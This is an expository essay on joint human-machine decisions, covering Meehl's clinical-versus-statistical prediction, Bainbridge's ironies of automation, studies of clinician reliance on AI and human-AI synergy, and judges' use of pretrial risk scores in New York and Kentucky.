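# Joint decisions by people and machines: how algorithms help and disturb human judgement

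## What a joint decision by a person and a machine is

A joint decision, or hybrid decision, is one that depends on both a person's judgement and a machine's output. The machine can be as simple as a points table that a clerk adds up by hand or as complex as a chat assistant. Researchers have compared people's judgements with those of formulas since the 1920s, and by the early 1980s engineers and psychologists were also studying the operators who monitor automated plants and aircraft. Joint decisions now occur in hospitals, courts, welfare offices and financial markets, and in private life when someone asks a chatbot what to do.

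A decision is joint when it depends on both a person and a machine. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who reads medical images, has to decide whether a chest X-ray calls for a further scan. Software has put a box around a faint shadow in the left lung and given it a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. She might decide differently without the box, and a colleague who saw the same box might not agree with her. *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, by Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, uses a narrower definition, in which the human and machine processes blend in pursuit of a shared goal. The wider definition is more useful where there is no shared goal, as on a stock exchange, where traders and trading programs compete but produce a price together.

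Coupling is how the two sets of actions fit together, meaning which side goes first, what each side sees, and which can stop the other. If the radiologist studies the image before the box appears, she can compare the box with her own opinion, but she may never form one if the box is there from the start.

### Three arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the machine advises and the person decides. A radiologist, for example, may be given a machine's score, but nothing happens to the patient until she acts. She has discretion, meaning she can decide against the score.

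In other joint decisions, the machine decides and the person may intervene. Suppose the hospital lets the software clear every scan that scores below 0.1, but a radiologist can reopen any of them. If she does nothing, the software's decision stands. Autopilots and the control systems of chemical plants work this way. Rules about human oversight, which require that a person can understand, check and overrule the machine's output, matter most in these cases.

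In other settings, such as trading, many people and many machines react to one another and nobody decides the overall outcome. The hospital can gradually become such a setting too. If engineers retrain the software every year on diagnoses that doctors made with the boxes in view, they create a feedback loop in which the doctors' judgements shape the software and its outputs shape the doctors' next judgements.

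Staff may not share decisions with a machine in the way their organisation's rules describe. The rules may say that a radiologist decides, but if she has a minute per image and accepts every box the software draws, she is not making the decision herself. To find out how decisions are made in practice, one has to look at how much staff rely on the machine.

### Reliance, and what can go wrong or right with it

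Reliance is how far a person lets the machine's output determine the final decision. A radiologist who orders a further scan for every shadow the software marks, and for no others, relies on it completely. Whether that is wise depends on how good the software is and on what her own judgement could have added.

Automation bias means following the machine's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. For example, a radiologist orders a scan because the machine has drawn a box around a shadow that she would otherwise have recognised as a blood vessel. A missing box can have the same effect, if she passes over a tumour that she would have found without the machine. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice that one would accept from a person. For example, the radiologist dismisses the box, though she would have ordered the scan if a colleague had pointed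 at the same spot.

Both definitions depend on what the doctor would have done otherwise. A doctor who follows a false mark shows automation bias only if she would have avoided the mistake unaided, and a doctor who ignores a mark shows aversion only if she would have accepted the same advice from a colleague. Hospital records seldom show this, so researchers need an opinion that the doctor gave before she saw the output, a comparison group, or an experiment that presents identical advice under different labels.

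Two further terms describe what happens over many disagreements. Human correction means that the machine is wrong more often than right when the person overrules it. For example, of 50 boxes that the radiologists dismissed, 35 were false alarms. Algorithmic correction means that the person was wrong more often than right when the machine's view prevails over theirs. For example, of 50 shadows that the radiologists thought harmless until they saw the box, 35 were tumours. One clinic can show both, since the two figures come from different patients.

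Suppose the radiologist alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and the software alone reads 90 correctly. If together they get 87 right, that is augmentation, which means that person and machine do better than the person alone. If they get 93 right, that is synergy, which means that they do better than either alone. Measuring synergy raises its own difficulties. The distinction matters because a radiologist who simply copied the software would go from 80 to 90 and count as augmented, though she contributed nothing.

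The subject is hard because the box affects her in several ways at once. It tells her something about the shadow, but it also draws her eye to the left lung and perhaps away from the right one, and the 0.8 may make her surer than the image warrants. She may also search less thoroughly because she knows that software has already checked the scan. If the diagnosis turns out wrong, she can blame the software while its makers blame her. This is one reason why some sociologists speak of distributed agency, the view that an action is spread over people and machines and belongs to no single one of them. The help is hard to separate from the disturbance because a mark on an image helps largely by redirecting attention.

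### Meehl: the formula against the expert

In the older of the two lines of research behind the subject, researchers asked whether experts or formulas predict better. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave this question its classic form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical prediction means that a person weighs the facts in his head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. Statistical prediction means that a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, turns the facts into a forecast, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

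The earliest comparison comes from Illinois in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as age and earlier offences, and counted how many favoured success on parole (Grove and Meehl 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Two of them were right in 85 and 80 per cent of their forecasts of success, compared with 76 per cent for the count, but in only 30 and 51 per cent of their forecasts of failure, compared with 69 per cent for the count (percentages from Meehl's book, reproduced in the reading notes *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). The psychiatrists also left out an unknown number of doubtful cases, whereas the count covered everybody.

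Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical and clinical forecasts, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the statistical forecast was about as good as the clinical one or better. Grove and Meehl later argued that the exception rested on faulty statistics and should have counted as a tie. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, relapse into crime or recovery from psychosis, and in 1954 Meehl did not think they supported a sweeping law.

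The later evidence is much broader. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies, covering medical diagnosis, job performance and business failure, among other subjects. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8. "Clearly" means a gap roughly as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Meehl was not a neutral judge, since the thesis was his own. But the conditions mostly favoured the experts. In most of the studies they had all the facts that went into the formula and more, and the formula had the advantage in none. The eight studies in which the expert was clearly better had nothing obvious in common.

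Experts can still be useful, because the facts that go into a formula are often expert judgements. In a 1941 study, a scale for predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy combined 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff, making an overall judgement, identified 52 per cent. The staff observed well enough but were worse at combining their observations, which suggests a division of labour in which people make the observations and a formula combines them.

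Professionals answered all this by saying "we use both". Grove and Meehl reply that if the equation forecasts that an applicant to dental school will succeed and the admissions committee forecasts that she will fail, the school cannot both admit and reject her, so somebody has to decide which forecast to follow. The reply is sound, but it leaves open whether an expert who has *seen* the formula's forecast might do better than the formula. An early study in Meehl's book tested this. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* records that fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, forecast the grades of 543 new university students. When they knew the statistical forecast, their own forecasts tended to be less accurate than it was, though the difference was of only borderline statistical significance. Yet the weak forecasters did as well as the strong ones once they could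 use the statistical table. In the terms above, the study showed augmentation for the weak counsellors and no sign of synergy.

Meehl also wondered why so few colleagues changed their practice. In 1986 he listed reasons including fear for their jobs, damage to their professional self-image, and a feeling that an equation treats a person as an object. His list already included much of what researchers now study as algorithm aversion.

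### Bainbridge: what automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why it goes wrong to let good formulas and control systems do the work and keep a person on hand for emergencies. She was a psychologist at University College London, and her main examples were process plants, where computers already ran normal operation and an operator sat in the control room. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

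Her argument starts with the designer, who thinks the operator is unreliable and wants to get rid of him. The designer automates every task he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary set of tasks for which nobody has planned any support. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Experienced operators who only watch for long enough become beginners again. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work. It is especially harmful because operators have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more than ordinary skill.

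Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

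Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

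The step about checking applies most directly to the radiologist. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure that it does the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations as they happen, because it is faster and takes more into account, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to check a decision it was not good enough to make.

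She concludes that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone in active control of the process could carry out. Some remedies follow, though each has a drawback. Operators can run the plant by hand for part of every shift, or practise on simulators, but a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Computers can work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, at some loss of efficiency. Automatic systems should also fail visibly, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it can no longer be controlled. The final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training, since the work itself provides no practice.

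Bainbridge's evidence on computers that only advise is more mixed. She expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking. In one study, performance fell with computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator, so help may be most useful when people are busy. She added that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will have the same problems as any team in which nobody knows who is responsible for what.

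*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it mostly concerns operators with little to do until something breaks. How far it applies to joint decisions depends on how the person and the machine share the work. A radiologist who still reads every image stays in practice, so the point about fading skill applies to her only weakly. If the software clears the easy scans by itself, she is much closer to the operator's position, and the scans left to her are the hard ones. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea. They define an irony as any solution that increases the problem it should reduce, and they look for ironies in training, procedures and design as well as in automation.

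Meehl's evidence suggests that when an expert and a formula disagree, the formula is usually the safer choice. Bainbridge's reasoning suggests that a person supervising a machine that decides better than she does has no good way of telling when to step in. Together they imply that a person improves on a good machine only if she brings something it lacks, such as a fact missing from its data, and if the way they work together gives her the time and authority to use it.

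Seven cases test that: judges with risk scores, child-protection screeners with a family score, doctors with image-reading systems, Dutch officials reviewing childcare benefits, the stock-market crash of May 2010, people who consult chat assistants, and Go players who learn from programs stronger than any human. The cases combine people and machines in different ways, and each has documents or measurements that make it possible to compare what the people did with the machine's output. They are not a representative sample, because inquiries follow scandals and crashes, not uneventful decisions. The cases are therefore better evidence of how joint decisions go wrong or right than of how often they do.

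## When person and machine together beat the better of the two

To find out whether a radiologist adds anything to her software, a hospital needs three facts about each scan: her initial judgement before seeing the software's output, the output itself, and her final decision. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) built a theory of synergy on these three facts in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, without assuming anything about how the doctor reasons or how the software works. Each judgement is a yes or a no, such as fracture or no fracture, and they code it 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

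### Eight patterns of reliance

The person's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Campagner and colleagues call these reliance patterns and write each as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the machine was wrong, and the person kept her opinion. The counts below come from two of the seven clinical studies they re-examined. In one, medical staff read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the other, endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) judged video clips of abnormal tissue in the bowel.

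| Pattern | What happened | ECG study | Bowel study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and the person stayed wrong | 168 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person ended up right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The person was wrong, the machine was right, and the person kept her opinion | 102 | 251 |
| 011 | The person was wrong, the machine was right, and the person changed her mind | 71 | 827 |
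| 100 | The person was right, the machine was wrong, and the person gave in | 12 | 540 |
| 101 | The person was right, the machine was wrong, and the person kept her opinion | 71 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person ended up wrong | 0 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and the person stayed right | 415 | 6,464 |
| All | | 840 | 10,580 |

Person and machine agree in four of the patterns. The person usually keeps the shared answer, whether it is right (111) or wrong (000). Occasionally she abandons it, which can correct a shared error (001) or replace a right answer with a wrong one (110). A second look at the image may change her mind, or she may distrust the machine so much that its agreement makes her doubt her own answer.

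In the other four patterns, the person and the machine disagree. Pattern 100 is automation bias. Pattern 010 may be algorithm aversion, or the person may cling to her first opinion whoever contradicts it, and the counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What synergy requires

Human correction means that the person overrules the machine correctly more often than harmfully, or Pr(101) > Pr(010), where Pr is the share of all cases with a given pattern. Algorithmic correction means that she gains by giving in to the machine more often than she loses, or Pr(011) > Pr(100).

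The main result, Theorem 1, concerns people who never abandon their answer when the machine agrees with it. For such people, the pair shows synergy exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold, which can be shown by simple counting.

When the person agrees with the machine or gives in to it, the pair's final decision is the same as the machine's output, so the pair can do better or worse than the machine only when the person overrules it. Each correct overruling (101) puts the pair one case ahead of the machine, and each harmful one (010) puts it one case behind. The pair therefore beats the machine if and only if correct overrulings outnumber harmful ones.

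Now compare the pair with the person working alone. The final decision differs from her first judgement only when she changes her mind. Each change for the better (011) gains a case and each change for the worse (100) loses one. So the whole theorem comes down to two subtractions:

Pr(pair right) − Pr(machine right) = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

Pr(pair right) − Pr(person right) = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

If people do sometimes abandon an answer they share with the machine, both lines gain the term Pr(001) − Pr(110) on the right-hand side (Campagner and colleagues, Theorem 4). People can therefore cancel out their good corrections by often abandoning correct shared answers, or make up for poor corrections when they happen to replace wrong shared answers with right ones.

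The equations also show that one kind of correction is enough for synergy, and which kind depends on who is more accurate alone. If the machine is more accurate, a pair that beats it also beats the person, so human correction is enough. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough.

Designers often aim for "appropriate reliance", which means that people follow correct advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they follow it. This does not guarantee that person and machine together will beat the better of the two. Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree on 100 diagnoses, and the machine is right in 80 of them. The doctor follows it in 50 of those 80 cases and overrules it in 18 of the 20 where it is wrong, which meets both conditions. But she has made 18 correct overrulings and 30 harmful ones, so the machine alone would have made 12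 more correct diagnoses.

Meehl used the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person is right to overrule a machine, usually because she has information that it lacks. In his example, a formula predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good it is, because it doesn't take that fact into account. A doctor who wrongly overrules the machine also believes that she has found a broken leg, so human correction can produce synergy only if she finds real ones more often than she imagines them.

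### Two clinical studies

In all seven studies, clinicians made a diagnosis by themselves, then saw the machine's output, then made a final decision. The ECG study involved 21 medical professionals from the University Hospital of Siena, 20 recordings and a simulated AI. The staff alone were right in 59 per cent of their decisions, the simulated AI in 70 per cent and the pair in 66 per cent. The machine clearly helped the staff, who corrected 71 wrong decisions after seeing its output and abandoned only 12 right ones. But they overruled it correctly 71 times and wrongly 102 times. In one other case, the final decision was right although both had been wrong. The pair therefore made 558 correct decisions, 60 more than the staff alone and 30 fewer than the machine.

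The staff had some sense of when to keep their own opinion. When they were right and the machine was wrong, they kept it in 71 of 83 cases, or 86 per cent. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they kept it in 102 of 173 cases, or 59 per cent. Because the machine was right in about twice as many of the disagreements, they still kept more wrong opinions than right ones, and were less accurate than if they had always followed the machine.

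In the bowel study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 clips with the help of a real AI tool. Alone, the endoscopists were right 77 per cent of the time and the tool 73 per cent, while together they reached 80 per cent. Both kinds of correction contributed to this synergy. The endoscopists overruled the tool correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They changed their minds for the better 827 times and for the worse 540 times.

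Those 540 cases represent a lot of automation bias. The endoscopists accepted a wrong output in 36 per cent of the cases where they had been right at first, compared with 14 per cent for the ECG staff. An evaluation that counted only how often clinicians followed a wrong machine would have ranked the endoscopists, whose pairing with the machine was successful, below the ECG staff, whose pairing was not.

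### Is there a dominance trap?

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a strong machine can make people less willing to correct it, so the pair no longer benefits from what the people know. Readers can check whether that happened using the last two columns of the table below, which are calculated from the published counts.

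| Study | AI | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Pair | Kept a right opinion when the machine was wrong | Kept a wrong opinion when the machine was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 91% | 84% |
| ECG | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding in the gut | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 85% | 63% |
| Inflamed small bowel | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 85% | 66% |
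| Spinal X-rays | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 90% | 19% |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 78% | 66% |
| Bowel clips | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 64% | 23% |

In the four studies without synergy, clinicians defended their correct opinions at least 84 per cent of the time, more often than in two of the three studies with synergy. Their trouble was that they also defended most of their wrong opinions. This is close to the opposite of "dominance", which suggests that clinicians gave way to the machine.

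A simpler explanation is that the pair beat the clinicians alone in all seven studies, so even a small improvement counted as synergy wherever the clinicians were already better than the machine. In the colitis study, an improvement of less than two percentage points was enough. The ECG staff improved by seven points with the machine's help, but this did not count as synergy because the machine alone was eleven points ahead of them.

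Synergy is still possible when the machine is the stronger of the two. If the ECG staff had, like the endoscopists in the bowel study, kept 64 per cent of their right opinions and 23 per cent of their wrong ones, they would have overruled the machine correctly about 53 times and wrongly about 40 times. Together they would then have beaten the machine alone, even though it was far better than the staff.

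These seven studies cannot show what makes people selective. Clinicians gave up most of their wrong opinions in both studies that used a real AI, but kept most of them in all five that used a simulated one. A real system's output may contain clues to its quality that simulated output lacks, but the studies also differ in their tasks and participants. The evidence is thin too. Three of the seven studies belong to one project with 274 participants, the X-ray study used only 12 images, and in the small-bowel study person and machine together made only 21 fewer correct decisions out of 4,480 than the machine alone. Campagner and colleagues present the studies as an illustration, not a controlled test.

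### The average over a hundred experiments

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. These reported 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance.

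To compare different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On average, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.64, which shows augmentation. It did worse than the better of the two parties by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no synergy on average.

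Results vary widely around the average. In 140 of the 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks, or 44 per cent, person and machine together were more accurate than the better of the two alone. Such gains are therefore fairly common in experiments, though some will be due to chance.

The result depended most on whether the person or the machine was stronger alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 when the machine was stronger. In one of the experiments, the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy the same and changed only the task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the machine 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to classify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time,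 the machine again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This may well be true of the bird-watchers, since changing answers at random would not have taken them from 81 to 90 per cent. But the pattern would appear to some extent even without such insight. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision. People who mostly keep their own opinion end up near their own level, plus whatever they gain from the advice. If they were already better than the machine, a modest gain is enough for synergy. The colitis study fits this account, because its clinicians were worse than the ECG staff at knowing when to keep their own answer and still achieved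 synergy.

The type of task also mattered. The combination fell short of the better party by 0.27 when people chose between options or gave a number, but was ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, although the 34 effect sizes from creative tasks were too few to rule out a true average of zero for those tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. In a decision, by contrast, person and machine usually each produce a complete answer, and someone has to choose between them.

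Showing people the machine's confidence and explaining its output are popular remedies, but neither made a measurable difference on average. Dividing the work in advance looked more promising, though only three experiments tried it. In one, a model classified the images for which its predicted confidence was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Each image got only one judgement, so nobody had to settle disagreements. Together, the people and the model were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the model alone.

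These results come from experiments and may not hold in ordinary work. In medicine, few studies have followed clinicians using a system in realistic conditions, as Wilson, Natali and colleagues point out in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*. The results also leave out tasks that neither the person nor the machine can do alone. A single accuracy score treats all errors alike, though a hospital may accept a few more false alarms if its doctors catch the rare fatal mistake.

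### What has changed with newer models

There were reasons to expect improvement. In the experiments from 2020, the combination of person and machine fell short of the better of the two by 0.56, while in those from the first half of 2023 it was slightly ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Most of these experiments also predate the spread of generative AI, systems such as chat assistants that produce text or images and can revise them in response to a person.

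The improvement has not carried over to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis only for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier set. The combination was better than the person alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

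Experiments that divided the work between person and machine again had better results, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Experiments that explained the machine's output had larger gains over the person alone. Neither finding establishes a cause, since these experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

The new figure for synergy is less certain than the size of the review suggests. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a measure of how well the machine performed alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The review also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably older than those now in use.

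In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. For each question, their combined system then chose either the model's answer or the people's majority answer, depending on how confident each side was. The combined system scored 69.3 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone.

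People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even always choosing the better answer could not have raised accuracy by much more than that. The system could also seldom identify those questions, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people directly, by showing them the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. But they improved mainly where the model's suggestion was correct. Where it was wrong, the improvement was small and could have been chance. In the terms above, this is algorithmic correction with little human correction.

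Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks where people could contribute more. They selected 3,957 items on which current models often fail, such as judging whether a plan is dangerous or whether an AI system is lying, and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Voting in groups of three, people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, while a model from Anthropic's Sonnet series was right on 65.3 per cent. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the group or the model had it would have been right on 78 per cent.

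Shi and colleagues tested 260 set-ups for choosing between the human's and the machine's answer. Even with the best rule for each set-up, picked after the results were known, the outcome was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the machine alone, whichever was better.

Assistance made people worse at correcting the model's errors. In one version, they saw three candidate answers from the model in random order, each with a rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but on the items that the model got wrong by itself, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. In another version, a model from Google's Gemini series broke each task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on the items that model got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

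This is the erosion that the dominance trap describes, and it appeared with a model barely better than the people. The order of events may explain why it appeared here and not in the clinical studies. The clinicians had committed to a diagnosis before they saw any output, whereas Shi and colleagues' participants saw the model's answers before forming their own. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and people differ, and Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted people do not establish cause and effect. It still supports designs that have people form their own answers before they see the model's.

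The human groups' errors overlapped less with a model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. A referee who always picked the better answer would therefore have gained more from pairing either model with people than from pairing the two models.

Synergy is possible with current systems. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much stock to order. A standard mathematical method recommended an order, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. This chain scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two shorter ones, in which either a person or the language model worked from the mathematical recommendation alone. The full chain therefore combined three sources, and the person in the shorter chain also had help from the mathematical method.

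Practice may explain part of the difference between good and bad results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, without practice. This gives participants almost no chance to learn where the machine tends to go wrong, which they need to know to correct it.

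When participants got feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better party alone, and otherwise slightly worse, though neither average was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the machine also explained its output. The combination did worse by 0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and tended to do better by 0.30 with both, though the second estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes. An explanation may make a wrong output more persuasive until people have seen some explanations turn out to be bad.

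None of the 74 papers varied feedback deliberately, so the link could reflect other differences between the experiments, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. They add that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. A radiologist who dismisses a box may wait months to learn whether the shadow was a tumour, and may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital.

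## Judges and risk scores

A judge learns even less about her mistakes than a radiologist does. If she keeps a defendant in jail until his trial, she never finds out whether he would have stayed out of trouble and come back to court. A risk score gives her a forecast based on the records of thousands of earlier defendants, which her own experience cannot provide.

### What goes into a score

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. A sentencing risk score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Some scores come from simple points tables, much like Burgess's count for the Illinois parolees. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* reproduces the table that the state's courts used from March 2011 to July 2013. Each question carried a fixed number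 of points, with more for serious matters. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk.

More than 40 US counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which has nine inputs covering the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. The PSA gives separate scores for the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the three scores into a recommendation, and each jurisdiction can adjust this formula to its resources and tolerance of risk.

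The judge sees all this at a bail hearing, which may last only a few minutes. She can release the defendant on his promise to return or require him to deposit money first. Her legal task is to set the lowest bail that will bring him back to court and keep the public safe. The score is only advice, and she is free to decide against it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes predictions from recommendations, which people often lump together as "the algorithm". A prediction estimates how likely misconduct is, while a recommendation is advice on what the judge should do about it. A 20 per cent chance that a defendant will miss court does not settle whether he should have to pay bail. That also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which whoever writes the recommendation has already decided.

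### What an algorithm could achieve in New York

The best-known argument for risk scores comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on New York City court cases heard between 2008 and 2013. It used only facts the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, and left out race, ethnicity and gender. It mainly predicted failure to appear in court, because New York law allowed judges to consider only that risk.

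In one simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, algorithmic release decisions cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. In another, they cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The paper uses "crime" for whatever outcome the algorithm is predicting, including a missed court date. Violent crime and racial disparities also fell.

To get these figures, they had to solve the selective-labels problem, which arises because researchers know the outcomes only for people a judge released. If the algorithm would release a man the judge jailed, no record shows how he would have behaved. Researchers cannot safely assume that he would have behaved like a released man with the same file, because the judge may have jailed him for something not in the file.

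The way courts assign cases provided part of the solution. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, and count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. They know these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 80. If fewer missed court than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm's ranking was a better guide to whom to jail than the strict judge's decisions. This method can only test the effect of jailing more people. To estimate how many jailed people could safely be released, researchers still need assumptions about people whom no judge released.

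The simulations also simplify the judge's work. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the paper, notes that the researchers considered only whether to release or detain defendants, not whether to set bail or how much. It adds that judges may react to things outside the file, such as the defendant's demeanour.

A more basic objection is that a judge who departs from the algorithm may have a different aim or better information, as a report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) points out. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test of whether any consistent set of aims, together with accurate predictions and some private information, could explain a judge's decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that he applied it to 758,027 decisions in New York City, and that at least 32 per cent of the judges failed.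 So some judges do make mistakes of prediction, but the result does not show whether the other judges had good reasons for departing from the algorithm.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges who overrode an algorithm. In their setting, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance.

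All this makes a strong case that a good algorithm could choose better than many judges. However, the simulated gains are for a system in which the algorithm makes the decisions, and American courts leave those decisions to judges.

### Kentucky: the effect of a recommendation

In June 2011, House Bill 463 required Kentucky's judges to consider the risk score. It also introduced a recommendation against money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Over the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020).

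Most judges already had the scores before the reform, so Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, where the recommendation was new, with high-risk cases, where no such change occurred. Decisions without money bail became 50 per cent more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases.

She then looked at borderline cases. Defendants with 13 points got the lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their records were nearly the same. The two groups also had different labels, "moderate" and "high", but this was already true before June 2011, so she subtracted the difference between the groups before that date from the difference after it. The rise for borderline cases was about 40 per cent.

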